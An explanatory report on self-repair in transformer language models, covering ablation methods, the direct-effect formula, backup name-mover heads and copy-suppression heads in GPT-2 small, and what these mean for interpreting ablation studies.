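# Self-repair in language models: backup heads, the Hydra effect and what they do to ablation studies

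## Ablation, direct effect and the definition of self-repair

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of such a network compute, often test a part by disabling it and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. The prediction often worsens less than the size of the part's contribution would suggest, because later parts of the network change their output and partly compensate. This compensation is called self-repair.

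Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first reported self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found that some parts copied a name to the output only after the researchers disabled the parts that normally do so. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar when they disabled whole layers of a larger model. The word "repair" does not imply a purpose here. A model never runs with a part missing in ordinary use, and researchers still disagree about why compensation happens at all.

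### A transformer as a sum

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position in the text. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a fixed vector that the model learned for that token. It then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a block of simple units called neurons. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and brings a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it puts most of its weight on that token. The MLP layer works on each position separately.

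None of these parts overwrites the vector. Each one computes a vector of its own from the current total and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A component, in what follows, is any part that adds its output to the residual stream: an attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Heads have short names, so that L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. After the last layer the residual stream at a given position is

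r = C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where C₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the components. The same unrolled sum appears in a recent survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, as the reason why one can split a transformer's computation into additive shares. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do exactly this.

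Two more steps turn r into a prediction. The final normalization divides r by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. The unembedding matrix then supplies one vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of w with the rescaled stream gives that token's logit, the score that the model assigns before it turns scores into probabilities:

logit = (r · w) / S + b

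Here b is a constant for each token. Adding the same amount to all the logits does not change the probabilities, so researchers usually subtract the average logit first or look at the difference between two logits.

Since r is a sum, the logit is a sum too, as long as S stays fixed. Component i supplies the term

direct effect of i = (Cᵢ · w) / S

which is the amount that its own output adds to the token's logit with everything else at its normal value. A direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token means that the component raises that token's logit by 0.5. The figure can also be negative. A component that acts at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction at all, because its output can only get to the final position through some later attention head.

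The condition about S matters because removing a component changes the length of r, which changes S and therefore every other component's share. This rescaling is itself a source of self-repair. Researchers usually compute all direct effects with the S of the undisturbed run and count any change in S separately.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers can compute a component's direct effect from a single unmodified run of the model. To ablate a component, they replace its output during a run and let the run continue. A transformer has no "off" value for a component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, so researchers have to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

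Wang and colleagues argued against replacing a component's output with zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output as a kind of constant offset. They used the average instead. Their test sentences were of the type "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and they took the averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is copying a name. Resample ablation does the same. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both methods also keep the network's internal values closer to their usual range than zeros do. Resampling is noisy, however. When McGrath and colleagues drew replacements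 from 15 other prompts, the ablated layer's direct effect fell to about zero on average but varied widely from one replacement to the next.

The effect of the ablation method depends on the experiment. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when the experimenters removed the parts they had identified as necessary for a prediction. When they instead kept those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. Zeroing the rest of the network also removes the components that were working against the prediction, which makes the remaining parts look better at producing it than they are.

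Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a more general criticism of ablation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied models judging statements true or false, and placed every intervention on a scale where +1 leaves a neuron's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 replaces it with the signal of the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation were at different points on the scale for different prompts. Two ablations of the same neuron can therefore remove quite different amounts of its signal, so any measure of self-repair depends on the replacement used.

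### Total effect, and what one would expect

The total effect of an ablation is the whole change in the logit when everything after the ablated component is free to respond:

total effect = Δlogit = logit in the ablated run − logit in the normal run

The ablation also changes the component's own direct effect by ΔDE, from (C · w)/S to (C′ · w)/S, where C′ is the replacement output. With zero ablation, ΔDE is exactly the negative of the original direct effect. With resampling, it is usually close to that, because the output from an unrelated text rarely favours the right token.

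The two quantities would be equal if S did not change and no later component used the ablated component's output. In practice, later components do use it. A head that copies "Mary" into the residual stream raises the logit of "Mary" directly, and its output is also part of the input to every later layer. Ablating the head removes the direct contribution and presumably disrupts some of those later computations too. McGrath and colleagues therefore expected ablation to do at least as much damage as the direct effect indicates, and probably more, but it did less for most prompts and layers of the model they studied.

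### The formula

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what happened to the logit and what should have happened from the loss of the component's own contribution alone:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Their example is an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token's logit. Removing the head gives a ΔDE of about −0.5, and the logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing else in the network changed. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount the rest of the network has restored.

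Because the logit is built additively, those 0.3 logits must come from changes in later components' direct effects or in the scale factor. Self-repair can therefore be written as the summed changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus a remainder due to normalization. In the example, a later head's direct effect might have risen from 0.1 to 0.3 and an MLP layer's from −0.4 to −0.3. The MLP layer would still lower the correct token's logit, but by 0.1 less, which counts as 0.1 logits of self-repair.

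The sign of the result is easy to misread, so the table shows a few cases. The second row is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows use made-up figures for comparison.

| Direct effect before ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the logit ends up higher than before |
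| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a component that lowered the logit |

The last two rows have the same self-repair value but opposite interpretations. If the ablated component was lowering the logit, removing it should raise the logit, and compensation pulls it back down, so we expect a negative value. If the component was raising the logit, a negative value means later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

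Breakage also complicates the positive figures, since the formula gives a net amount. If later components restore 0.4 logits and the loss of useful input removes another 0.1, the measured self-repair is 0.3, which understates the amount restored. The problem is worst for components early in the network, which tend to have almost no direct effect and a large total effect. For them, the formula mostly measures the loss of the input they normally provide to other components, whether or not anything compensated. The formula is most informative for components in the later layers that act directly on the output.

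Self-repair is also hard to express as a percentage of the direct effect, because a given head's direct effect is near zero on most tokens and dividing by it can produce very large ratios. To deal with this, Rushing and Nanda looked only at the 2 percent of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, and capped some of their percentages between 0 and 100. Figures like "30 percent repaired" depend on these choices.

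In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) extend the same calculation to groups of heads. They use the sentences about Mary and John and measure the name margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other one. The deficit is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost, and the harm is the fall in the margin at the output. Repair is deficit minus harm. They split it into three parts: heads that normally lower the correct name's logit and now lower it less, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the final normalization. When they zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. The heads that normally lower the correct name's logit supplied 0.32 of that, and the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

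### Two toy models

A component can have a large direct effect and a total effect of zero for two quite different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate them with a network reduced to one line:

y = x + f(x, u)

The component of interest passes on its input u unchanged, so its output is x = u. The function f represents everything that comes later, and the final output is y. If we ablate the component by setting x to 0, which functions f would leave y unchanged?

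One answer is f = −x, so the later part always cancels the component. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. With an input of 2, the component adds 2, the later part adds −2, and y is 0. After the ablation, both add 0, and y is still 0.

The other answer is a function that equals 0 when x = u and u otherwise. The later part then adds nothing while the component is working and supplies the missing amount when it is not. With an input of 2, the intact network gives 2 + 0 = 2 and the ablated one gives 0 + 2 = 2.

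In both networks the component's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0, so the formula gives a self-repair of 2 for each. But in the erasing network the component never affected the output, while in the other network it produced the output of 2 until it was ablated. The value of the later part before the ablation distinguishes the two cases, since it was −2 in the first network and 0 in the second. The wiring also differs. The erasing function requires only x as input, while the function that takes over requires u, which must reach it by a route that bypasses the ablated component.

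McGrath and colleagues use the term "self-repair" only for the second network. Rushing and Nanda's formula covers both networks, and this report uses that broader definition. Real models show partial versions of both behaviors, often in response to the same ablation.

### Freezing

Freezing a component means holding its output at the value it had in the unablated run, so that the component cannot respond to the ablation. The researcher first runs the model on a text without ablating anything and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the same text again, ablates the component of interest, and overwrites the output of each component to be frozen with its stored value as the computation reaches it.

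If every later component and S are frozen during the ablation, the logit changes by exactly ΔDE, the direct part. If nothing is frozen, it changes by the total effect. Self-repair is the gap between these two changes. In the toy networks, freezing f at its original value gives an output of 0 − 2 = −2 in the erasing case and 0 + 0 = 0 in the other, each 2 below its original output.

Freezing only some components shows which of them were responsible for the compensation. Gupta and colleagues did this in Pythia-410M after removing heads whose direct contributions to the name margin totalled 0.797 logits. With nothing frozen, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the margin rose by 0.067. When they froze the heads that had increased their contribution, the margin fell by 0.078. When they also froze the two heads that normally lower the correct name's logit, it fell by 0.728,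 most of the 0.797 logits removed.

Partial freezing does not always give such a clear result. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the deficit was 0.888 logits, but freezing both groups of heads produced a fall of 1.770, about twice as much. The unfrozen components still react to the mixture of ablated and frozen outputs, and their reactions can add to the fall.

The meaning of a reported "direct" effect also depends on which components the study allows to recompute. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with path patching, which freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLP layers recompute. Their direct effect therefore includes any response from the MLP layers and is not quite the quantity in the formula above.

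### Importance and damage

Self-repair is a practical problem because researchers use ablation to decide which components matter. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, a set of components counts as necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour. This is measured as a total effect, with the rest of the network free to respond. Self-repair therefore lowers the score of the component that produced the behaviour in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that it can also hide the substitute, because a component that contributes only after another is removed looks idle in the intact model. A small drop after an ablation is thus weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The direct effect is not conclusive either, because in the erasing network above it was large for a component that never affected the output.

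## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

In indirect object identification, the model must supply the name of the person who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name is Mary. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates for this task and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher and its probability was 49 percent.

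### The circuit

A model can solve the task by finding all the names so far, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. They worked backward through the model's computation from the output, starting with the heads that had a large direct effect on the name margin, then searching for the heads that influenced those, and so on to the early layers.

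The first step is to detect the duplicate at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads, such as L3H0, attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads, such as L5H5 and L6H9, also detect the repetition, but they rely on two earlier heads, L2H2 and L4H11. These earlier heads attend to the previous token and copy information about it forward, so the position after the first "John" contains the information that "John" came before it. The induction heads match the second "John" with this information and attend to that position. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both add information about the position of the first "John" to the residual stream.

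The second step moves this information to the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Four heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, because their output reduces the attention that later heads give to "John". An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position, compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position, and gives the most weight to the best matches. The S-inhibition heads change where later heads attend because their output becomes part of the input from which those heads compute their queries.

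This output contains two signals, one about the position to avoid and one about the name to avoid. The researchers separated them by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were wrong. The resulting margins were close to a simple sum:

name margin ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's position. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns the other name. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the name signal. With both reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16 logits.

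In the third step, three name-mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) copy the remaining name to the output. Their attention from the word "to" to "Mary" averages 0.59, and the more attention they pay to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues checked whether these heads copy names in general. They took the model's early representation of a name, multiplied it by the head's output weights and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

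Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary", the right answer, but lower its logit even in the intact model. These negative name movers do so through a mechanism called copy suppression.

### The knockout

Most steps in the circuit involve several heads that do similar things. Wang and colleagues suspected they might have missed some name movers, so they mean-ablated all three known ones at once. These heads have the largest positive direct effects on the name margin of any in the model, yet ablating them reduced the margin by only about 5 percent, or roughly 0.18 logits.

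The researchers then measured direct effects again in the ablated model. Heads that had previously made a small positive contribution were now the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the margin by less than before, and L10H7 now raised it. Some S-inhibition heads also had a positive direct effect. Wang and colleagues excluded every head that already had a role in the circuit. Of the rest, they kept the eight whose effect was above 2 percent and named them backup name movers. They acknowledge that the choice of eight was arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

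The eight heads are a mixed group. In the intact model they fall into four types:

| Heads | Attention from the last word | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| L9H0, L10H1, L10H6, L10H10 | Mostly to "Mary", like the name movers | Copy "Mary" |
| L10H2, L11H9 | Equally to "Mary" and the first "John" | Copy both names |
| L11H2 | More to the first "John" | Copies mainly "John" |
| L9H7 | To the second "John" | Copies "John", the subject of the clause |

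Wang and colleagues say in their main text that L9H7 copies the subject of the clause, and in their appendix that it writes "negatively". These descriptions agree if "negatively" refers to the name margin, since raising John's logit lowers the margin. L11H2 also favours the wrong name in the intact model.

Another problem with the list is that L9H0 and L9H7 cannot have changed their output in response to the knockout. They are in the same layer as two of the ablated name movers and one layer before the third. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so both received the same input with and without the name movers. Their measured effect could change only through the final normalization or through later MLP layers, which the researchers recomputed after the knockout. L9H0 looks more like a weak name mover that was active all along. The other six heads are in layers 10 and 11, where the output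 of the name movers in layer 9 can reach them.

Wang and colleagues did not know how the compensation worked. They guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### What the backup heads respond to

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They ablated the name movers and compared every later head's direct contribution to the name margin before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change, because they now pushed "Mary" down less. Other heads, including the backup heads, had contributed little before the ablation but now raised the margin.

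Both changes come from where the heads attend. A name mover adds its output to the residual stream at the last word, and later heads compute their queries from that stream. When a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less to it. Ablating the name movers removes this influence, so the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and, because they copy what they attend to, raise the logit for "Mary". No part of the model has to detect the ablation for this to happen.

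Part of the evidence for this account comes from the model's weights. For each pair of a name mover and a later head, McDougall and colleagues multiplied the relevant weight matrices to calculate how the later head's attention to each name depends on which name the name mover has copied. They did this for 141 names, each time ranking the copied name among all 141 by the attention it would receive. The median rank tended towards 1 for the negative heads, which means that they attend to the copied name, and towards 141 for the backup heads, which means that they avoid it. This calculation involves no ablation, so the suppression of the backup heads is built into the intact model's weights.

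It is less clear which part of a name mover's output suppresses the backup heads. An obvious candidate is the component along the unembedding direction of "Mary", the vector w in the formula for the logit. A name mover raises Mary's logit by writing along w, so this component in the residual stream indicates that earlier heads already predict "Mary". If the backup heads depended on it, deleting it from their input should make them compensate just as ablating the name mover does.

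McDougall and colleagues tested this by editing the name movers' output and letting the edit affect only the queries of later heads. In one version they kept only the part of the output along Mary's unembedding direction, and in the other they removed only that part. They edited L10H7 in the same way because the two negative heads compensate for each other. They also froze the normalization scale. Removing the part along Mary's unembedding direction changed the contribution of most backup heads only a little.

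A second experiment had a similar result. The researchers added increasing multiples of L9H9's output to the input from which later heads compute their queries. The negative heads attended more and more to "Mary", even when the researchers added only the part along her unembedding direction. The backup heads should have attended less and less to her, but adding that part alone did not produce this decline. Something else in the name movers' output must control the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues could explain which heads influence the backups and in which direction, but not what this other signal represents.

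### Measuring the hand-off

Gong and colleagues measured the same heads again in 2026. They used one main sentence template, with four samples of 96 prompts each, and replaced the name movers' output with zeros instead of averages. Their margins are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the name margin before and after the ablation:

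| | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Name margin at the output | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three name movers contributed almost as much as the whole margin, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28 logits, or 11 percent. The contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, but this gain of 1.11 logits was only about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads gained 1.17 logits. This group includes the two negative heads, which probably explain much of its gain, given what McDougall and colleagues found. Some of the backup heads' gain may come from rescaling, because Gong and colleagues calculated each run's contributions with that run's own normalization factor.

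The backup heads were already active before the ablation, together contributing 0.57 logits. On average, they put 0.19 of their attention from the last word on the right name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. L10H6, a typical example, put 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model but added only 0.07 logits to the margin. After the ablation, it added 0.21 logits.

The backup heads responded more strongly as more name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers one at a time, starting with the one whose individual ablation had the largest effect. The average size of the backup heads' outputs rose by 3 percent after the first removal, 8 percent after the second and 15 percent after the third. The backup heads also became more important to the prediction, as the average loss from ablating one of them rose from 0.046 logits in the intact model to 0.102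 logits once all three name movers were gone. Randomly chosen heads showed almost no change on either measure. The same pattern appeared when the researchers gradually weakened the name movers instead of removing them.

The backup heads change when the name movers are missing. To measure how much the model's answer depends on this change, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backup heads at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, to about 1.7, so this change does support the model's answer.

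However, the loss was only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backup heads had gained, probably because the unfrozen heads could compensate for the frozen ones and because freezing a head's output does not undo the rescaling by the final normalization. The comparison with random heads is also noisy. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the four samples.

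Heads outside the original list of backups also matter. Gong and colleagues developed a search method that ranks heads by how much their importance grows after an ablation. Only four of its top eight heads were on the original list, but freezing those top eight lowered the margin by 0.90 logits, more than freezing the original eight did. Ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together lowered the margin by 1.30 logits, almost twice the sum of the eleven individual effects (0.67), as one would expect if the two groups compensate for each other. The right name still led by about 1.27 logits, half the original margin.

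### Whether backup heads are a distinct kind of head

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even when the name movers are intact. They also replaced the backup heads' usual input with the residual stream that the name movers receive, and the backup heads began to move names. This replacement has the same effect as zeroing every attention head and MLP layer between the two groups. The result suggests that both groups respond to the same information, and that something added in between normally stops the backup heads from acting on it. Rushing and Nanda give no figures for either observation, so it is hard to say how often or how strongly the backup heads move names in ordinary text.

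Another way to compare the two groups is to look at what their weights would do with a name, whatever the sentence. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a general method for this. For each head, they multiply the embedding matrix, the head's own output weights and the unembedding matrix:

M = E · W · U

Each row of M corresponds to a token that the head might attend to, and the entries in the row measure how much the head would then promote each output token. For GPT-2 models, a name counts as copied if the highest entry in its row is the one for the name itself. Elhelo and Geva classify a head as a name copier if this holds for at least 15 percent of the names they test.

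The threshold is low, but the scores predict behaviour. In Meta's much larger Llama-3.1 8B, the name-copying score correlated at 0.95 with what the heads did when the model processed names. Removing the heads with the highest name-copying scores reduced one model's accuracy on name-copying prompts from 100 to 24 percent, while removing random heads had no effect. Across the functions they studied, Elhelo and Geva found both heads that earlier researchers had identified and unreported heads with similar functions. A list of heads from one task can easily miss others that can do the same job.

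Gong and colleagues used a related test on GPT-2 small itself, without ablating anything. They looked for heads that attend from the last word to the right name and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three known name movers. The researchers then excluded any head whose contribution came close to that of the weakest name mover, which left five weak contributors. All but L11H1 and L11H6 were on the original list of backups.

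When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the direct contribution of these five heads rose by 0.187 logits, compared with 0.047 for similar heads outside the family. The test had therefore identified heads that would compensate, using only data from the intact model. It also placed name movers and at least some backups in a single family, where the main visible difference between heads is how much each contributes on this type of sentence.

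The original classification depends on the knockout in another way. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads, and it reproduced the intact model's margin about as well as the full circuit did. It did much worse than the model only when they removed further heads from both, because the model still had its backup heads. Without such a test, they would have had little reason to include most of the eight backup heads in the circuit.

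"Backup" is therefore best understood as a head's role in a given task. There is a good case that the four backup heads that behave like name movers are the same kind of head as them, and one of the four, L9H0, does not respond to the ablation. The case is weaker for the other four, which copy both names or the wrong one in the intact model. The six backup heads in layers 10 and 11 differ from the layer 9 name movers in that they come late enough for those name movers to influence them. But L10H0 is also in layer 10 and counts as a name mover, so position alone does not separate the groups.

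### GPT-2 medium

The division into three main heads and eight backups may also be specific to GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters and 384 attention heads instead of 144. In a preliminary look at this model, Wang and colleagues again found that a small set of heads directly affected the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, studied the larger model in more detail. They found the same overall process of detecting the duplicate, inhibiting attention to it and copying the remaining name. The most important copying heads included L15H14, L16H15 and L18H5, but many heads in the last third of the model also contributed, which makes it harder to distinguish main heads from backups.

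These heads also copy words other than names. Merullo and colleagues gave short descriptions of coloured objects to GPT-2 medium and asked for the colour of one of them. Most of the heads that copied names when the task was to supply a name copied colours in this one, and 25 of the 32 most important heads in the circuit were the same for both tasks. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 small that a head's label reflects the task researchers found it in.

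The negative heads differ more between the two models. In GPT-2 small they attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, so the margin partly recovers when the name movers stop promoting "Mary". Merullo and colleagues found one active negative head in GPT-2 medium, L19H1, which attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of that wrong name. It contributed more to the margin than any other head. Because it already helps the right answer, it cannot compensate as L10H7 does, by no longer lowering the logit of "Mary".

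Even models of the same size can differ. McDougall and colleagues looked briefly at a version of GPT-2 small trained separately at Stanford. After they ablated its name movers, one later head lowered the correct name's logit by less than before, much as the negative heads do in OpenAI's model. But before the ablation, this head attended equally to "Mary" and the second "John", unlike the negative heads in OpenAI's model.

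## Copy suppression: heads that push down the predicted word

On the name task, L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, which makes it odd that training produced them. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that, on average, it improves the model's predictions. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. They call this copy suppression.

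The paper's example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Earlier layers predict "love", a word they can copy from the text. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" as the top prediction. Without L10H7, the model continues with "love".

### The weights behind each step

An attention head has two jobs, choosing where to attend and computing what to add to the residual stream. A separate matrix governs each. If r is the residual stream at the current position and x is the residual stream at an earlier one, then, leaving out normalization and constants,

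attention score of x = r · W_QK · x

output = sum of a · W_OV · x over all positions

Here a is the attention weight that the head computes from the scores. W_QK, the query-key matrix, combines the weights that produce queries and keys. W_OV, the output-value matrix, determines what the head adds when it attends to x. For copy suppression, the score should be high when r contains a prediction of the token at x, and W_OV · x should point away from that token's unembedding vector.

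McDougall and colleagues tested the two matrices separately, without running the model on any text. They represented an earlier token by the first MLP layer's output for that token alone, because later layers of GPT-2 small use that output more than the raw embedding. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP layer reduced the model's average loss (the prediction error that training minimizes) from 3.047 to 3.044.

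For L10H7's output, they calculated how attending to a single token would change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that".

To test attention, they used the unembedding vector of one token as the query, as if the residual stream contained only a prediction of that token, and calculated the attention score of every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token had the highest score in 95.72 percent of cases. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current word might also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The researchers repeated the test with the representation of the current word as the query and found a much weaker match, which shows that L10H7 responds to the word the model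 is about to predict rather than the one it has just read.

The pattern is less consistent in real text, where a word that received more than 10 percent of L10H7's attention was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24 percent of cases. Sometimes the head lowered a closely related word more, such as "prison" after "prisons". Simplifying the query worked less well, because when the researchers reduced it to the unembedding direction of the attended word, the head's attention to that word often dropped a good deal. Other information in the residual stream must therefore also affect where L10H7 attends.

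### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions for which L10H7 was most useful. In 80 percent of the sample, the head attended to an earlier word that the model was already predicting and lowered that word's logit. In one such text, about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess passwords", earlier layers predict "Adobe" again instead of "passwords".

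They also removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect survived. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

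share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9 percent. For the 1 percent of predictions on which the head had the most influence, it was 88.1 percent.

The 76.9 percent figure is easy to over-read because the procedure keeps the head's real attention weights and only restricts which tokens they apply to. It does not explain how strongly L10H7 attends in a given case. Recalculating attention from the predicted words alone recovered 25 percent of the effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61 percent. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50 percent on parts of the original test, but none scored as high as L10H7 on the whole test. The evidence that the mechanism exists, from the weight tests and the "Adobe" cases, is stronger than the evidence that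 it accounts for exactly 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

### From copy suppression to self-repair

A head that suppresses predicted words will suppress less when the prediction is weaker. Suppose that a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a negative head subtracts 1.2. After an ablation of the name mover, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, the negative head attends to her less, and it now subtracts only 0.3. These numbers are illustrative:

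| Contribution to the logit of "Mary" | Intact model | Name mover ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +2.0 | 0 |
| Negative head | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Sum | +0.8 | −0.3 |

The name mover's direct effect was 2.0, but the logit falls by only 1.1, so self-repair is −1.1 − (−2.0) = 0.9. The negative head lowers the logit of "Mary" in both runs, but lowers it less when the name mover is ablated, and this difference accounts for all of the repair. This is a partial version of the erasing network in the first section, where a later part cancels an earlier one. The name mover's direct effect overstates its net contribution because the negative head was already cancelling some of it.

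The 39 percent of self-repair that McDougall and colleagues attribute to L10H7 and L11H10 is the sum of the two heads' shares, where x is a head's direct contribution to the name margin before the ablation of the name movers and y is its contribution afterwards:

share of one head = (y − x) / sum of (y − x) over all later heads

The 39 percent is a share of the later heads' combined change, not of what the name movers lost, and it excludes the MLP layers and the final normalization. The paper's text describes ablating all three name movers, but the relevant figure's caption mentions only the layer 9 heads, so it is unclear whether the ablation included L10H0. The 39 percent is still in line with Gupta and colleagues' GPT-2 XL result, in which heads that lower the correct name supplied about a third of the repair.

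Most of the other 61 percent came from heads that respond in the opposite way, including the backup heads:

| | Attention to "Mary" after the ablation | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Falls | Lowers her logit |
| Backup heads | Rises | Raises her logit |

Both changes increase the name margin, which is why a measurement of total self-repair cannot distinguish them.

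If this account of the negative heads is right, their preference for "Mary" should depend on the name movers. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the negative heads receive from the name movers with the equivalent from sentences containing three unrelated names. Both heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. A head that lowers both names equally doesn't change the margin of "Mary" over "John", and one that lowers "John" slightly more increases it. This may be why Wang and colleagues found L10H7 contributing positively after their knockout.

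McDougall and colleagues conclude that the 39 percent is almost entirely copy suppression, but this depends on how strictly one defines the term. When they broke down L10H7's preference for "Mary" over "John" by source, the part of the name movers' output along Mary's unembedding direction contributed slightly less than the rest of that output. The name movers clearly control the negative heads, but only partly through their prediction of "Mary".

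The same mechanism makes the two negative heads compensate for each other. When L10H7 lowers a word's logit, it weakens that prediction and leaves L11H10, in the next layer, less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction strong, so L11H10 suppresses it more. About half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss (its effect through later components) passes through L11H10. Self-repair lowers the logit here because the ablated head had been lowering it.

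### What suppressive heads do in the intact model

One possible benefit of copy suppression is better calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it gives a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time. Raising the logit of a word that is already almost certain reduces the loss only slightly when the word is right, but increases it a lot when the word is wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while L10H7 does the reverse more than any other head. They also write that removing L10H7's direct effect makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this finding and is probably a slip. L10H7 helps only on average, since it makes almost as many individual predictions worse as it makes better.

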